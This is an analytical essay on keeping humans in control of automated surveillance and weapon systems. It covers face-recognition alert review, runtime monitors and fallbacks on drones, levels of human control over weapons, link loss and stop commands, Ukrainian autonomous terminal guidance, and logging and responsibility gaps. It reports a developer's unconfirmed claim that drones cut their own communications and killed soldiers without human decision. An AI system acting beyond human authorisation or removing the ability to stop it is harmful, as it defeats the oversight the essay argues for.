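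The software's errors can overlap with people's in the same way. Mueller and her co-authors report earlier evidence that people tend to do worst on the face pairs where a face-matching network's score is least clear. In their own tests, people's similarity ratings correlated at about 0.5 with the system's scores for pairs showing the same person. The correlation seemed weaker for pairs showing different people, which matter more for false alerts, but the tests included only 16 such pairs.

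A case in Detroit shows how an organisation can make two checks dependent on each other. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* recounts the arrest of Robert Williams in January 2020, after face recognition wrongly linked him to a theft. Before the arrest, detectives put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. The contractor had seen only surveillance footage of the theft, and the software had selected Williams's photograph because it resembled the man in that footage. The contractor's choice therefore added very little independent evidence.

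Besides withholding the first reviewer's answer, an organisation can give the second reviewer different information, such as another camera angle or the person's height. It can also limit the second review to the alerts that the first reviewer accepts, about 29 of the 109 in the example, plus some rejected ones. Without the rejected ones, the second reviewer will soon realise that a colleague has already accepted every alert.

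### Planted alerts

Airports test the people who watch luggage scanners by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. A surveillance organisation can test its reviewers in a similar way, by planting alerts whose correct answers it already knows. It can then measure how often reviewers accept false alerts and reject true ones, which ordinary work seldom reveals.

The test needs many planted false alerts to give a precise result. If an operator accepts ten of 50, the rate at which they accept false alerts in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 per cent. If they accept 40 of 200, the range narrows to about 15 to 26 per cent. An organisation could use the smaller test to find operators who accept nearly every alert, but should not use it to rank the others.

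Planted alerts can also counteract the effect of errors being rare. Adding 200 false alerts to the Metropolitan Police's 2,000 a year would raise the false share from 0.5 to nearly 10 per cent, giving operators more reason to expect errors. The planted alerts should be as hard to judge as real ones, because obvious fakes would teach operators to spot fakes rather than real errors. They could, for instance, be pairs of strangers whom the software scores just above its threshold.

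The main danger is that someone acts on a planted alert. If an alert with a planted picture of a gun had gone through Baltimore County's system as the crisp packet alert did, armed police might have gone to the school because of a test. The system must therefore stop a planted alert automatically as soon as the reviewer answers.

A force can avoid this risk with a silent trial, in which reviewers judge real matches but nobody acts on them. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that compared faces with a watchlist of about 7,000 people. The officers wearing the cameras received no alerts, and other staff reviewed the matches later. Such a trial can reveal many of the software's errors without causing a wrongful stop. It is less useful for learning how an officer on the street would judge the same match when the person is about to walk away.

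### What the screen shows

There is some evidence that easy changes to the display can help. Mueller and her co-authors showed 54 participants the system's similarity score for each pair and showed 56 others only its verdict. The two groups were equally good at telling matches from non-matches, but those who saw the score were less biased towards answering "match". They also changed their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold, while the other group could not tell which verdicts were doubtful. Showing the score therefore seems sensible, provided that operators know where the threshold is and do not mistake the score for a probability.

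The arrangement of pictures can also affect how many errors people make. SARI, an Italian police system, compares a picture of an unknown person with a database and always returns 50 candidates, even if the right person is not in it. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, imitated this system with 180 untrained participants, who looked for a face in lists of 50. When the face was absent, participants made fewer false identifications if the screen showed several candidates in a grid than if it showed four in a column or one at a time. By contrast, many older eyewitness experiments found fewer false identifications when people saw faces one by one. But SARI's users can compare a candidate directly with the original picture, whereas an eyewitness relies on memory, so advice about line-ups may not apply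 to database searches.

Explanations are harder to assess. A common kind is the heatmap, a coloured overlay on the parts of a picture that most affected the software's answer. One way to make a heatmap is to cover random parts of the picture many times and record how the software's score changes. If covering the bow of a ship lowers the score for "military", the heatmap highlights the bow.

The sensor maker Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB illustrate this with a submarine's periscope in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025). In their scenario, the software can't decide whether a nearby vessel is civilian or military. A real classifier that they tried on a picture of a whaling ship gave 28 per cent to "training ship", which they treat as civilian, and 20 per cent to "patrol boat". The heatmap for the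 military label highlights something at the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a harpoon, concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

The example shows how a heatmap might direct an operator's attention, but it is not evidence that heatmaps improve decisions. The authors selected the picture, wrote the scenario and tested no operators. The officer might have recognised the harpoon just by zooming in. If the object had been a gun, the heatmap would have highlighted the same spot, because it shows which part of the image the software relied on, not whether the software classified the object correctly. The scenario also begins with the software reporting that its result is uncertain. If the software were confident but wrong, there would be no warning, and the officer would have less reason to open the heatmap.

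*Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. An operator who knows where to look can easily check for a harpoon, but a heatmap over the nose and eyes of two similar faces gives the operator little to verify. Before buying a display that uses heatmaps, a navy could show the same pictures to two groups of operators, one with heatmaps and one without. It could include some wrong answers that the machine gave with high confidence, then count how many errors each group catches and how many correct answers each group rejects.

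### Making it possible to reject an alert

An operator who recognises a false alert still has to reject it, and the organisation affects how easy that is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes working time, resources and clear responsibilities among the conditions for effective oversight, along with people's skills and the design of the technology.

The experiment on effort suggests that, as a first step, rejecting an alert should take no more clicks or paperwork than accepting it. Managers also need to state in advance that they will support an operator who rejects an alert for good reasons, even if the alert later proves true. Otherwise a cautious operator will learn to accept any doubtful alert, because a wrongly accepted alert usually passes to someone else within minutes, while a wrongly rejected one may lead to an inquiry.

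Supervisors should apply the same standard to wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected alerts. If they discuss only the wanted people whom operators missed, operators will probably start accepting alerts on weaker evidence, and more innocent people will be stopped. A regular review could take equal numbers of accepted and rejected alerts and ask whether each decision was reasonable given what the operator could see. Gaube and her co-authors also recommend communication between front-line staff and those who can change the system. For example, an engineer should be told if operators reject forty alerts in a month that were all triggered by the same advertising poster.

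Officers on the street also need to know what a rejection means. A clear rule could have required the officers who doubted Shaun Thompson's match to end the encounter unless they had another lawful reason to continue. In Baltimore County, a corresponding rule would have required the principal to check the alert's current status before calling the police, and the system to display the cancellation wherever it had displayed the alert.

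## Limits set in advance, lost links and the power to stop

Second reviewers and planted alerts help only if somebody is there to see an alert. A drone beyond radio range can't send alerts to an operator, and when a gun has five seconds to hit a missile, an operator has too little time to review one. In these cases, people can control the system only through decisions they made earlier, including what it should do when the link fails.

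### Turning a judgement into settings

Suppose a coastguard officer wants the patrol drone to look for people in trouble tonight and drop them a life raft, even if the radio link is down. The onboard software can't apply that instruction as it stands. Someone has to convert it into limits that a program can test, perhaps these (the figures are invented):

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Permitted objects | "Person in water" or "capsized boat" |
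| Area | A square with sides of 10 km, well away from the harbour |
| Duration | 22:00 to 02:00 |
| Number of actions | Two rafts, at least 500 metres apart |
| Required confidence | 0.9 in three pictures in a row |
| Conditions that end the mission | Fuel for less than 45 minutes, an unreliable position, or an order to return |

The drone may release a raft only when all the limits allow it. The limit on the number of rafts caps the damage, because even a useless classifier can waste only two. The required confidence sets no such cap and works only if the scores are well calibrated. The classifier will also probably make the same mistake on three pictures taken a second apart.

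The settings also fail to capture everything the officer meant. For example, the drone flies past a drifting boat with three exhausted people aboard because the boat has not capsized. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), a paper on checking drones in flight, observes that systems often fail, even when the programming is sound, because it is hard to specify every requirement completely and without contradictions. The officer could find such gaps by testing the settings on recorded scenes before approving them.

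### A monitor that checks each action

The software that finds boats is too complex to be a reliable judge of its own limits. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a common remedy called runtime assurance, in which engineers put a simpler, more thoroughly verified program alongside a function that they cannot verify to the standard aviation requires. On the patrol drone it would work like this:

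1. The main software proposes an action, such as a detour to inspect a boat.
2. The monitor predicts where the action would leave the drone.
3. It compares the prediction with the limits.
4. If the action would break a limit, the monitor blocks it and the drone carries out a fallback, such as climbing and circling.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) expresses the last step as a rule for choosing the command u:

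u = u_nom if u_nom is in U_adm, and u = u_safe otherwise

u_nom is the proposed command, U_adm is the set of permitted commands and u_safe is the fallback. The framework was written for cars, and it checks both whether the next move is safe and whether the vehicle could still complete its mission. Suppose a drone has fuel for 60 minutes, home is 35 minutes away and the rules require 10 minutes in reserve. A 20-minute detour that ends where it began would leave 40 minutes of fuel, but the drone needs 45 to get home with its reserve. The monitor rejects the detour, even though flying it poses no immediate danger.

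Predictions are uncertain, so somebody has to choose how much risk to accept. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (2020) simulates a drone that the wind pushes towards a no-fly zone. The monitor forecasts a spread of possible positions and corrects the course when the probability of entering the zone exceeds 5 per cent. But the paper defines that probability as the highest value for any one location in the zone. If ten locations had a 3 per cent chance each, the monitor would not correct the course, although the total risk could be as high as 30 per cent.

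The fallback also has to remain possible. A drone cannot return home, for example, if it has already used the fuel it needs to get there. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a way to plan each move so that a safe route to a recovery area still exists afterwards. In one simulation, a small drone aborts its landing and flies away into open space. The simulation assumed that the monitor always recognised perception failures, so it tested only the escape.

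A monitor can have less power than this. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a project that used safety requirements from the aircraft maker Volocopter. In a test flight, the monitor only reported to the remote pilot's ground station. The paper suggests starting this way and letting the monitor trigger automatic responses later. That seems sensible, since engineers can count its false alarms before they interrupt flights.

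How much a monitor can verify depends on its inputs:

| Limit | What the monitor can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A clock | Few, if the clock is sound |
| Number of actions | A counter on the release mechanism | Few, if the counter is sound |
| Position | Satellite navigation and motion sensors | Jamming, false signals, gradual drift |
| Type of object | The classifier's label, or a second classifier | Both classifiers may make the same mistake |
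| Civilian status, surrender, intent | Indirect signs only | The same signs can have several meanings |

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* explains why the last rows are difficult. A monitor needs trusted inputs, and engineers must be more certain of the monitor than of the function it checks. If a monitor uses the classifier's label to enforce "capsized boats only", it will approve a raft whenever the classifier mislabels the raft as a capsized boat.

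No sensor measures civilian status. A fishing boat can carry weapons, and a grey patrol craft can carry people it has just rescued. A boat that stops may be surrendering, or its engine may have failed. Designers should probably have the monitor block an attack whenever a camera detects a white flag or raised hands, but a camera's failure to detect a flag at night is poor evidence that nobody has surrendered.

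Designers can instead set a limit that the monitor is able to check. A monitor that cannot determine whether civilians are present can still keep the drone out of a harbour that someone has outlined on a map. Whoever draws the outline therefore makes the judgement about civilians.

### Rules that match control to the situation

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, propose rules for how much can be left to such limits. They adapt a scale of five levels from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

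| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a human chooses among them |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a human can override it |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks within the goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement |

In their view, human control has to catch malfunctions before they harm civilians, keep someone legally accountable, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives. L1 or L2 is the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions in the form of if-then rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the technology, and the "then" part states the level of control required. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest these starting points:

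- L3 may be enough for a target that people selected during planning, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed.
- L3 is also the minimum in simple surroundings, such as the high seas or a desert, if a human confirms that no civilians are there.
- L4 may be enough for purely defensive systems, such as the American Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles.
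- Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making call for L1 or L2.
- L5 is unacceptable, unless the area and time are so narrow that the choice of target is clearly a human's.

Amoroso and Tamburrini offer this as an alternative to two simpler approaches. One is a uniform standard, such as requiring a human to start every attack, which is close to Asaro's view. They object that it could ban missile defences that hardly anyone considers unlawful. The other is the Dutch government's "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control mainly when they plan an operation, much as Roorda recommended. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this can work for known targets whose positions people have mapped, but not for targets that a weapon comes across later, especially among civilians.

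Suppose a navy arms the patrol drone and sends it to find hostile small boats in three places:

| Place | Graded rules | A human starts every attack | Control in planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sea | L1 or L2, or L3 under an agreed exception | Required | The commander approves a class of boat, an area and a period |
| Fishing ground | L1 or L2 | Required | The same approval, although fishing boats may fit the class |
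| Harbour | L1 or L2, or L3 for a ship chosen in planning | Required | Reasonable only for a particular ship |

Over the empty sea, the graded rules favour L3 because of the surroundings, but L1 or L2 because the drone loiters and uses learned recognition. The difference between L2 and L3 may be slight in practice. If only one boat is in view, choosing from the software's suggestions (L2) is almost the same task as approving its selection (L3).

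Planning fails most clearly at the fishing ground, because the commander can describe a hostile boat only by features such as size and speed, which some fishing boats will share. Relying on planning is easier to justify in the harbour if the target is a particular moored warship. The graded rules would still require an operator to confirm the attack, and that operator might notice a ferry that had come alongside since the plan was made.

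The graded rules and the uniform standard thus give nearly the same answer in all three places. The graded rules mainly add a way to permit missile defence without relaxing the rule for everything else. That is an advantage in negotiations, and Amoroso and Tamburrini hope it would make a treaty more acceptable to states that own such defences. But the strict default is not binding until states agree on a treaty.

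The British Brimstone missile is a harder case because it can search for targets inside a box that its operator has drawn, but it cannot loiter. An operator would therefore waste it by firing without good reason to believe that the box contained a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider it borderline but would not make an exception for it, because the missile selects the target. They recount that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a human select the target by laser, since the purely autonomous one was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

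Their default would be a poor rule for the unarmed drone with its life rafts, because under L1 or L2 a broken link would mean that nobody gets a raft. The scheme is for weapons, so a coastguard that borrows its if-then form would need a different default.

### When an authorisation runs out

An officer who approves a mission at 22:00 judges the sea as it is at that time. Suppose the armed drone's area is then free of civilian boats, and that boats later enter independently at a steady average rate of one every eight hours. The chance that at least one has entered after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/8), which is 12 per cent after one hour and 39 per cent after four.

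A commander could decide that the approval lapses when this chance reaches 10 per cent. It would then last for very different times in the three places:

| Place | A civilian boat enters every | Approval lapses after |
|---|---|---|
| Empty sea | 8 hours | 51 minutes |
| Fishing ground | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Harbour | 1 minute | 6 seconds |

The rates are invented and the 10 per cent is a choice, but the calculation shows why one time limit would not suit all three places. The fishing ground and the harbour will usually contain civilian boats from the start, so the times calculated for them are too long. Enlarging the area also shortens the time an approval can last. Doubling the sides of the square doubles the border that boats can cross, which reduces the 51 minutes to about 25.

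Ending the approval whenever the drone detects a new boat would help more than a shorter time limit. If the software detected nine arrivals in ten, the approval could last more than eight hours over the empty sea and 21 minutes over the fishing ground. This assumes that the misses are random. If the software regularly misses boats without a wake, a drifting dinghy will not end the approval, however long it stays.

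If something relevant has changed and nobody has been able to take it into account, prior authorisation stops being a decision about the case at hand, even if much of its time limit remains. A useful test is whether the officer who gave the approval, shown the present scene, would recognise it as one the approval was meant to cover. An officer who approved attacks on fast boats in an empty sea did not consider a fast boat towing a dinghy full of people, even though that boat matches every setting the system was given.

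American policy has moved slightly in this direction. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive limited the duration of engagements. Its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), added limits on geographic area and other constraints. It also requires a new senior review if changes to a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings take it substantially outside what officials approved before. It gives no figures for any of these limits.

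Police authorisations can also become out of date. If a court withdraws a warrant for someone at noon and nobody updates the watchlist, British Transport Police's station cameras could still raise an alert for that person in the afternoon.

### When the link fails

A drone cannot directly tell a broken link from an operator who isn't sending anything. The ground station therefore often sends a short signal at regular intervals, and the drone treats the link as lost after missing several. Requiring more missed signals keeps brief interruptions from disrupting the mission, but the drone may then fly for longer without anyone in control.

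The drone can then return, wait, keep observing or act. Returning is the most predictable response and recovers the aircraft, but it abandons whatever the drone was watching. It also lets an enemy send the drone home by jamming it. Waiting in a circle suits a short interruption but uses fuel. If the drone keeps observing, it can store pictures for later, which is harmless over the open sea but raises privacy problems over a beach. Nobody on shore receives an alert in the meantime.

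The coastguard's drone could do these in stages. It might climb and circle for two minutes to try to regain the signal, then continue its search, and turn for home when it has 45 minutes of fuel left.

Whether the drone should also act depends on who chose the action and how recently. If an operator has looked at three people in the water and ordered a raft, and the link fails ten seconds before the drop, the drone should finish, because the operator judged this case and little can have changed. If the software finds the people after the link has failed, the only authority for the drop comes from the limits set at the start of the mission. That may be good enough for a raft, since three people could die if the drone waits and a mistaken drop would waste only the raft.

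Those consequences are reversed for an attack. Link loss also changes the level of control on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale. A weapon at L3 cannot attack without its link, because no approval can arrive. A weapon at L4 that keeps attacking after losing its link has in effect moved to L5, since nobody can override it. An enemy jamming that link would remove human supervision, probably without meaning to.

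### Ukrainian drones that finish an approach alone

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the operator's signal shortly before a drone reaches its target. Some drones can now complete the final approach using guidance that works without the signal. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the American research institute CSIS, reports that this guidance raised the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It also found that humans still made the decisions to engage.

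The figures come from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but its ranges imply an improvement of between three and a half and eight times. Success is also defined as arriving within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so the figures do not show whether the target was the right one.

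These drones were rare in 2024. Breaking Defense (2025), reporting on the same study, said that 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered that year definitely used AI guidance, and that such drones flew the last 100 to 1,000 metres autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) was more sceptical than CSIS. It quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw" and said that the drones had trouble following moving targets. It also described footage of a Russian Lancet-3 that locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

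The function seems to have spread since then. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (August 2026) relays a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment. He says that many Ukrainian drones now have the function, and that the operator identifies and marks the target before the software takes over. He also says that all the systems in use keep meaningful human involvement, though as a member of the regiment he is not a neutral source on this.

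If the operator actually selects the particular target, Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale would put the attack at L1, like a missile that locks onto a target its operator has chosen. The operator decided on that specific target only seconds earlier, but cannot reconsider once the link is lost. At an assumed speed of 25 metres a second, the last kilometre takes 40 seconds, long enough for an ambulance to arrive or for someone to surrender.

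A drone that searches for its own target after losing contact is a different case. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it finds and identifies the target on its own. This resembles Brimstone's box, except that a drone may search for longer. The expert warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians, and doubts that operators will disappear soon.

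*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that, in a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, ten drones cut their own communications, then selected and killed Russian soldiers with no human decision. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this and officially fields no such weapons. The article adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with the guided approaches that CSIS and El HuffPost describe. There is too little evidence for the developer's claim to draw conclusions from it about how Ukraine fights, but a small change to the better-documented guidance function, from following a marked target to searching for one, could remove the human choice.

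### What a stop command needs

Many policies rely on a person's power to stop the machine. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, for example, includes the principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. A stop command works only if someone notices that behaviour, a link carries the order, and the order takes effect before the harm is done.

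Suppose an operator notices 90 per cent of a drone's wrong actions, the link works in 80 per cent of those cases, and the order to stop arrives in time in 70 per cent of the cases where the link works. The operator would stop only about half of the wrong actions. A better stop button on the console would not change any of the three figures much.

Noticing often depends on the link as well, because the operator sees the drone's surroundings through it. If the signal fails, the picture freezes and the operator can no longer correct a mistake. Even with a perfect picture, a drone flying at 25 metres a second travels 250 metres while a person takes five seconds to notice a problem, three to decide what to do and two to get the order carried out. Some actions also cannot be reversed after a certain point. Nobody can recall a raft once the drone has released it, or a missile without an abort function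 once it has been launched.

The stop command also needs a specific definition, because cutting a drone's motors over a crowded beach could drop it onto people. For an aircraft, the command should usually trigger the same fallback that the monitor uses. A separate command should prevent any further release of rafts or weapons while the aircraft flies on.

Some weapons may be unable to receive orders. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports a Ukrainian analysis of captured Russian V2U drones, which found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. Because Ukraine is at war with Russia, the analysis needs independent confirmation. If it is right, nobody can stop a V2U after launch, and only limits built in beforehand can end its mission.

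Where there is a link, designers can make the weapon's permission to attack depend on it. For example, the operator's station could renew the permission every 30 seconds, and the weapon would lose it if a renewal failed to arrive. A broken link would then stop the weapon from attacking, instead of blocking the operator's stop command. The renewal should require some action from the operator, because a station that sent it automatically would keep the weapon active after the operator had left the room. Jamming would disarm such a weapon, an outcome Ukraine's engineers have been working to avoid. An armed force that rejects the arrangement for that reason has decided to accept attacks that nobody can call off, and should limit the area, duration and number of attacks accordingly.

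## Records and who answers for a wrong decision

When a drone or a weapon harms the wrong people, an investigator has to work out which of many earlier choices led to it. People's accounts can be unreliable. Crew on the *Vincennes*, for example, mistakenly reported that an airliner was descending. How much the investigator can establish depends largely on what the system recorded, and someone has to set up that recording in advance.

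### Reconstructing one alert

Suppose the coastguard's unarmed patrol drone is looking for smugglers. At 03:12 its software flags a small boat as a "fast boat", and the operator on shore confirms the alert. A patrol vessel intercepts the boat in the dark and collides with it, injuring a fisherman. It was an ordinary fishing boat, travelling at six knots. (The case and its figures are invented.)

To reconstruct the decision, the investigator needs eight items:

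| Item | What the investigator cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, including the drone's own position | Whether the software misread good data or received bad data |
| Software version | Whether the software now in use would make the same mistake |
| Thresholds, and who set them | Whether anyone knowingly accepted alerts as weak as this one |
| What the operator's screen showed | Whether the operator could see the nets on deck |
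| How long the picture was on the screen | Whether the operator had time to notice them |
| The alternatives on offer | Whether the operator could have asked for a second pass before sending a vessel |
| The response | Whether the operator confirmed the alert, or a time limit ran out and the system went ahead |
| State of the radio link | Whether the picture was live or had frozen half a minute earlier |

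The investigator may need the drone's navigation data, because the software calculates a boat's speed from two positions. At six knots, about 3 metres a second, the fishing boat covers 15 metres in five seconds. If jamming shifted the drone's estimate of its own position by 60 metres in that time, the boat could have seemed to cover 75 metres, which is 15 metres a second or 29 knots. The picture of the boat would look normal, so without the navigation data the investigator would probably blame the classifier or the operator.

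Logged times can also mislead a reader about how long an operator considered an alert. If an alert reaches the console at 03:12:00 but another alert occupies the operator until 03:12:36, an operator who answers the first alert at 03:12:40 has considered it for four seconds, although the log shows a gap of forty. The log therefore has to include the time when the picture appeared, and the clocks on the drone and the console have to agree.

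A log entry such as "approved" should name the person or program that gave the approval, because in a SAPIENT network a sensor may get its permission from other software. The log should also list everyone who received each message, since in Baltimore County the alert and its cancellation reached different people.

### Storage, security and privacy

A camera that takes ten pictures a second at 18 megabytes each produces about 1.3 terabytes in a two-hour flight. Compressed video might need only 9 gigabytes, but compression removes fine detail, so the investigator would no longer have exactly what the software analysed. As a compromise, the drone could continually overwrite its older raw pictures with new ones and save only the ten seconds around each alert. For the earlier flight with 118 alerts, this would take about 210 gigabytes.

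This keeps no record of boats in the tiles that the software discarded. A list of the time, position and score of all 9,882 discarded tiles would take about 200 kilobytes. If a boat later sank, the list could show that the drone had photographed the spot and that the software had scored the tile at 0.48, though not what was in the picture.

A record on board can also be lost with the drone. An attack drone destroys its own record, and if jamming has already cut the link, nobody receives the data from the final seconds. Sending the software version, settings and score ashore with each alert takes very little bandwidth. Pictures of the last approach are harder to preserve and may require a second drone to watch the first.

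An enemy who captures a drone could learn from its log what the software tends to miss. Encryption prevents this if only the shore station can decrypt the log. Tampering is a greater worry when the organisation that holds the log may be at fault. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing one entry invalidates every code after it. If an outside body holds the latest code, staff can't rewrite the log without detection, although they could still have left something out when the entries were first made.

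AESIA's *Records guide* (2025), non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervisor, recommends recording who opens a log, when and from where. It also advises getting authorisation before destroying records involved in a legal case.

With street cameras, the police may have promised to delete the evidence an investigator wants. Keeping every face for six months would help to explain missed matches, but it would also create a record of where thousands of innocent people had been. A force could instead keep scores without faces, plus a small random sample that only named auditors can open and that the force deletes within days. It could also preserve a particular recording when someone complains. This would work for people the police have stopped, because they know immediately and can complain within the 31 days that British Transport Police keep ordinary footage. It would help less with missed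 matches, because a person the system missed has no reason to complain.

### What the law requires systems to log

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. For remote biometric identification, they must contain at least:

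- the start and end of each use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. These duties will apply to biometric systems from December 2027.

The minimum logging requirements leave out the match threshold, the software version, what the reviewers saw and how long they looked. The general duty of traceability may well require some of these. AESIA's list of usual log contents includes the software version, settings, inputs and outputs, and the time of each action, but not what the operator's screen showed.

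The log contains the names of the people who verify a match under the two-person rule. If national law exempts the police from that rule, it is unclear whose names the log must contain. The minimum also means that police keep pictures of people whom the system wrongly matched, while they may delete pictures of everyone it did not match. This is hard to avoid, because someone whom officers wrongly stopped may need the picture as evidence.

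The Act does not cover purely military systems, and recent American rules on records apply to the earlier stage of software development. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes. If an AI assistant had written the drone's speed calculation, such a record could help an investigator trace the error, but it would contain nothing about the operator's four seconds.

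The Pentagon could still set a rule on operational logs through its directive on autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Negotiators on the United Nations text, by contrast, removed words including "traceability" in September, according to Human Rights Watch.

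### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Even when the record is complete, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes the best-known argument for this, starting from the premise that an army can fight justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. Sparrow considers this the least an army owes its enemies, and thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

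He then imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A court could try three candidates:

- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
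- The commander accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, as an artillery officer does. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders did not determine its choice.
- The machine made the choice, but punishing it would be meaningless because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be responsible for what they do. An army could hold the commander responsible anyway, but the punishment might be unjust. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

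Sparrow thinks requiring human approval would avoid the dilemma for a while, but that the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links would push armies to drop the requirement. A version of the problem remains even when a human makes the final decision. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons that mark aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire but relies on the computer's interpretation, much as the coastguard's operator relied on the label "fast boat".

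Some critics deny that there is a responsibility gap. The philosopher Michael Robillard concludes, in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), that there are "no killer robots, just us". Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem. Under that approach, a commander could answer for sending a weapon over a fishing ground, and officials could answer for approving the weapon without proper tests. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, by John Danaher, recommends the doctrines that courts have long used for people who do wrong through others, and points to a survey of them by the legal scholar Neha Jain.

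A senior officer could also agree beforehand to answer for whatever a weapon does. Agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it, but Sparrow's worry about unfairness is much weaker if the officer volunteered freely. The officer would also have a strong reason to insist on thorough testing.

For the surveillance systems in this field today, the critics seem to have the better case. Sparrow compares the weapons that existed in 2007 to artillery, and a boat classifier has no aims of its own that could relieve its users of responsibility for the result. However, his point about warnings should apply only to specific ones. A supplier that writes "results may be inaccurate" in the manual gives the coastguard nothing to act on, whereas "speed estimates are unreliable under jamming" would transfer some responsibility to whoever ignored it.

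Sharing a decision among many people can still leave a gap in responsibility like the one Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described between programmers and commanders. Each group can plausibly blame the other unless the log shows where the failure occurred.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the person nearest to the machine often gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology instead, whether or not the organisation intends this. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes a related effect, in which putting a human in the loop draws attention to the end of the process and away from earlier stages such as preparing the data.

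The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how much good records can establish. The airliner fell into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, and searchers did not find its flight recorders until 2011. As Elish recounts, ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot had disconnected, and one of the pilots had pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The nose was then so high that the computer rejected the sensor readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

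Investigators could therefore establish, almost second by second, what the pilots did and which warnings they heard, but who should answer for the crash was still open to dispute. The official French report listed the system's feedback, the crew's responses, communication and training among the causes. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft. In late 2025 a Paris appeal court was still hearing a manslaughter case against Airbus and Air France.

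Elish attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot that hands over to the pilot in the specified way counts as having worked correctly, whatever happens next, so only the pilot can be found to have failed. A drone contract can have the same effect. If it allows false alarms on 1 per cent of empty tiles, the software may meet its specification even when it flags the fishing boat, and the operator's confirmation is then the only "error" in the log.

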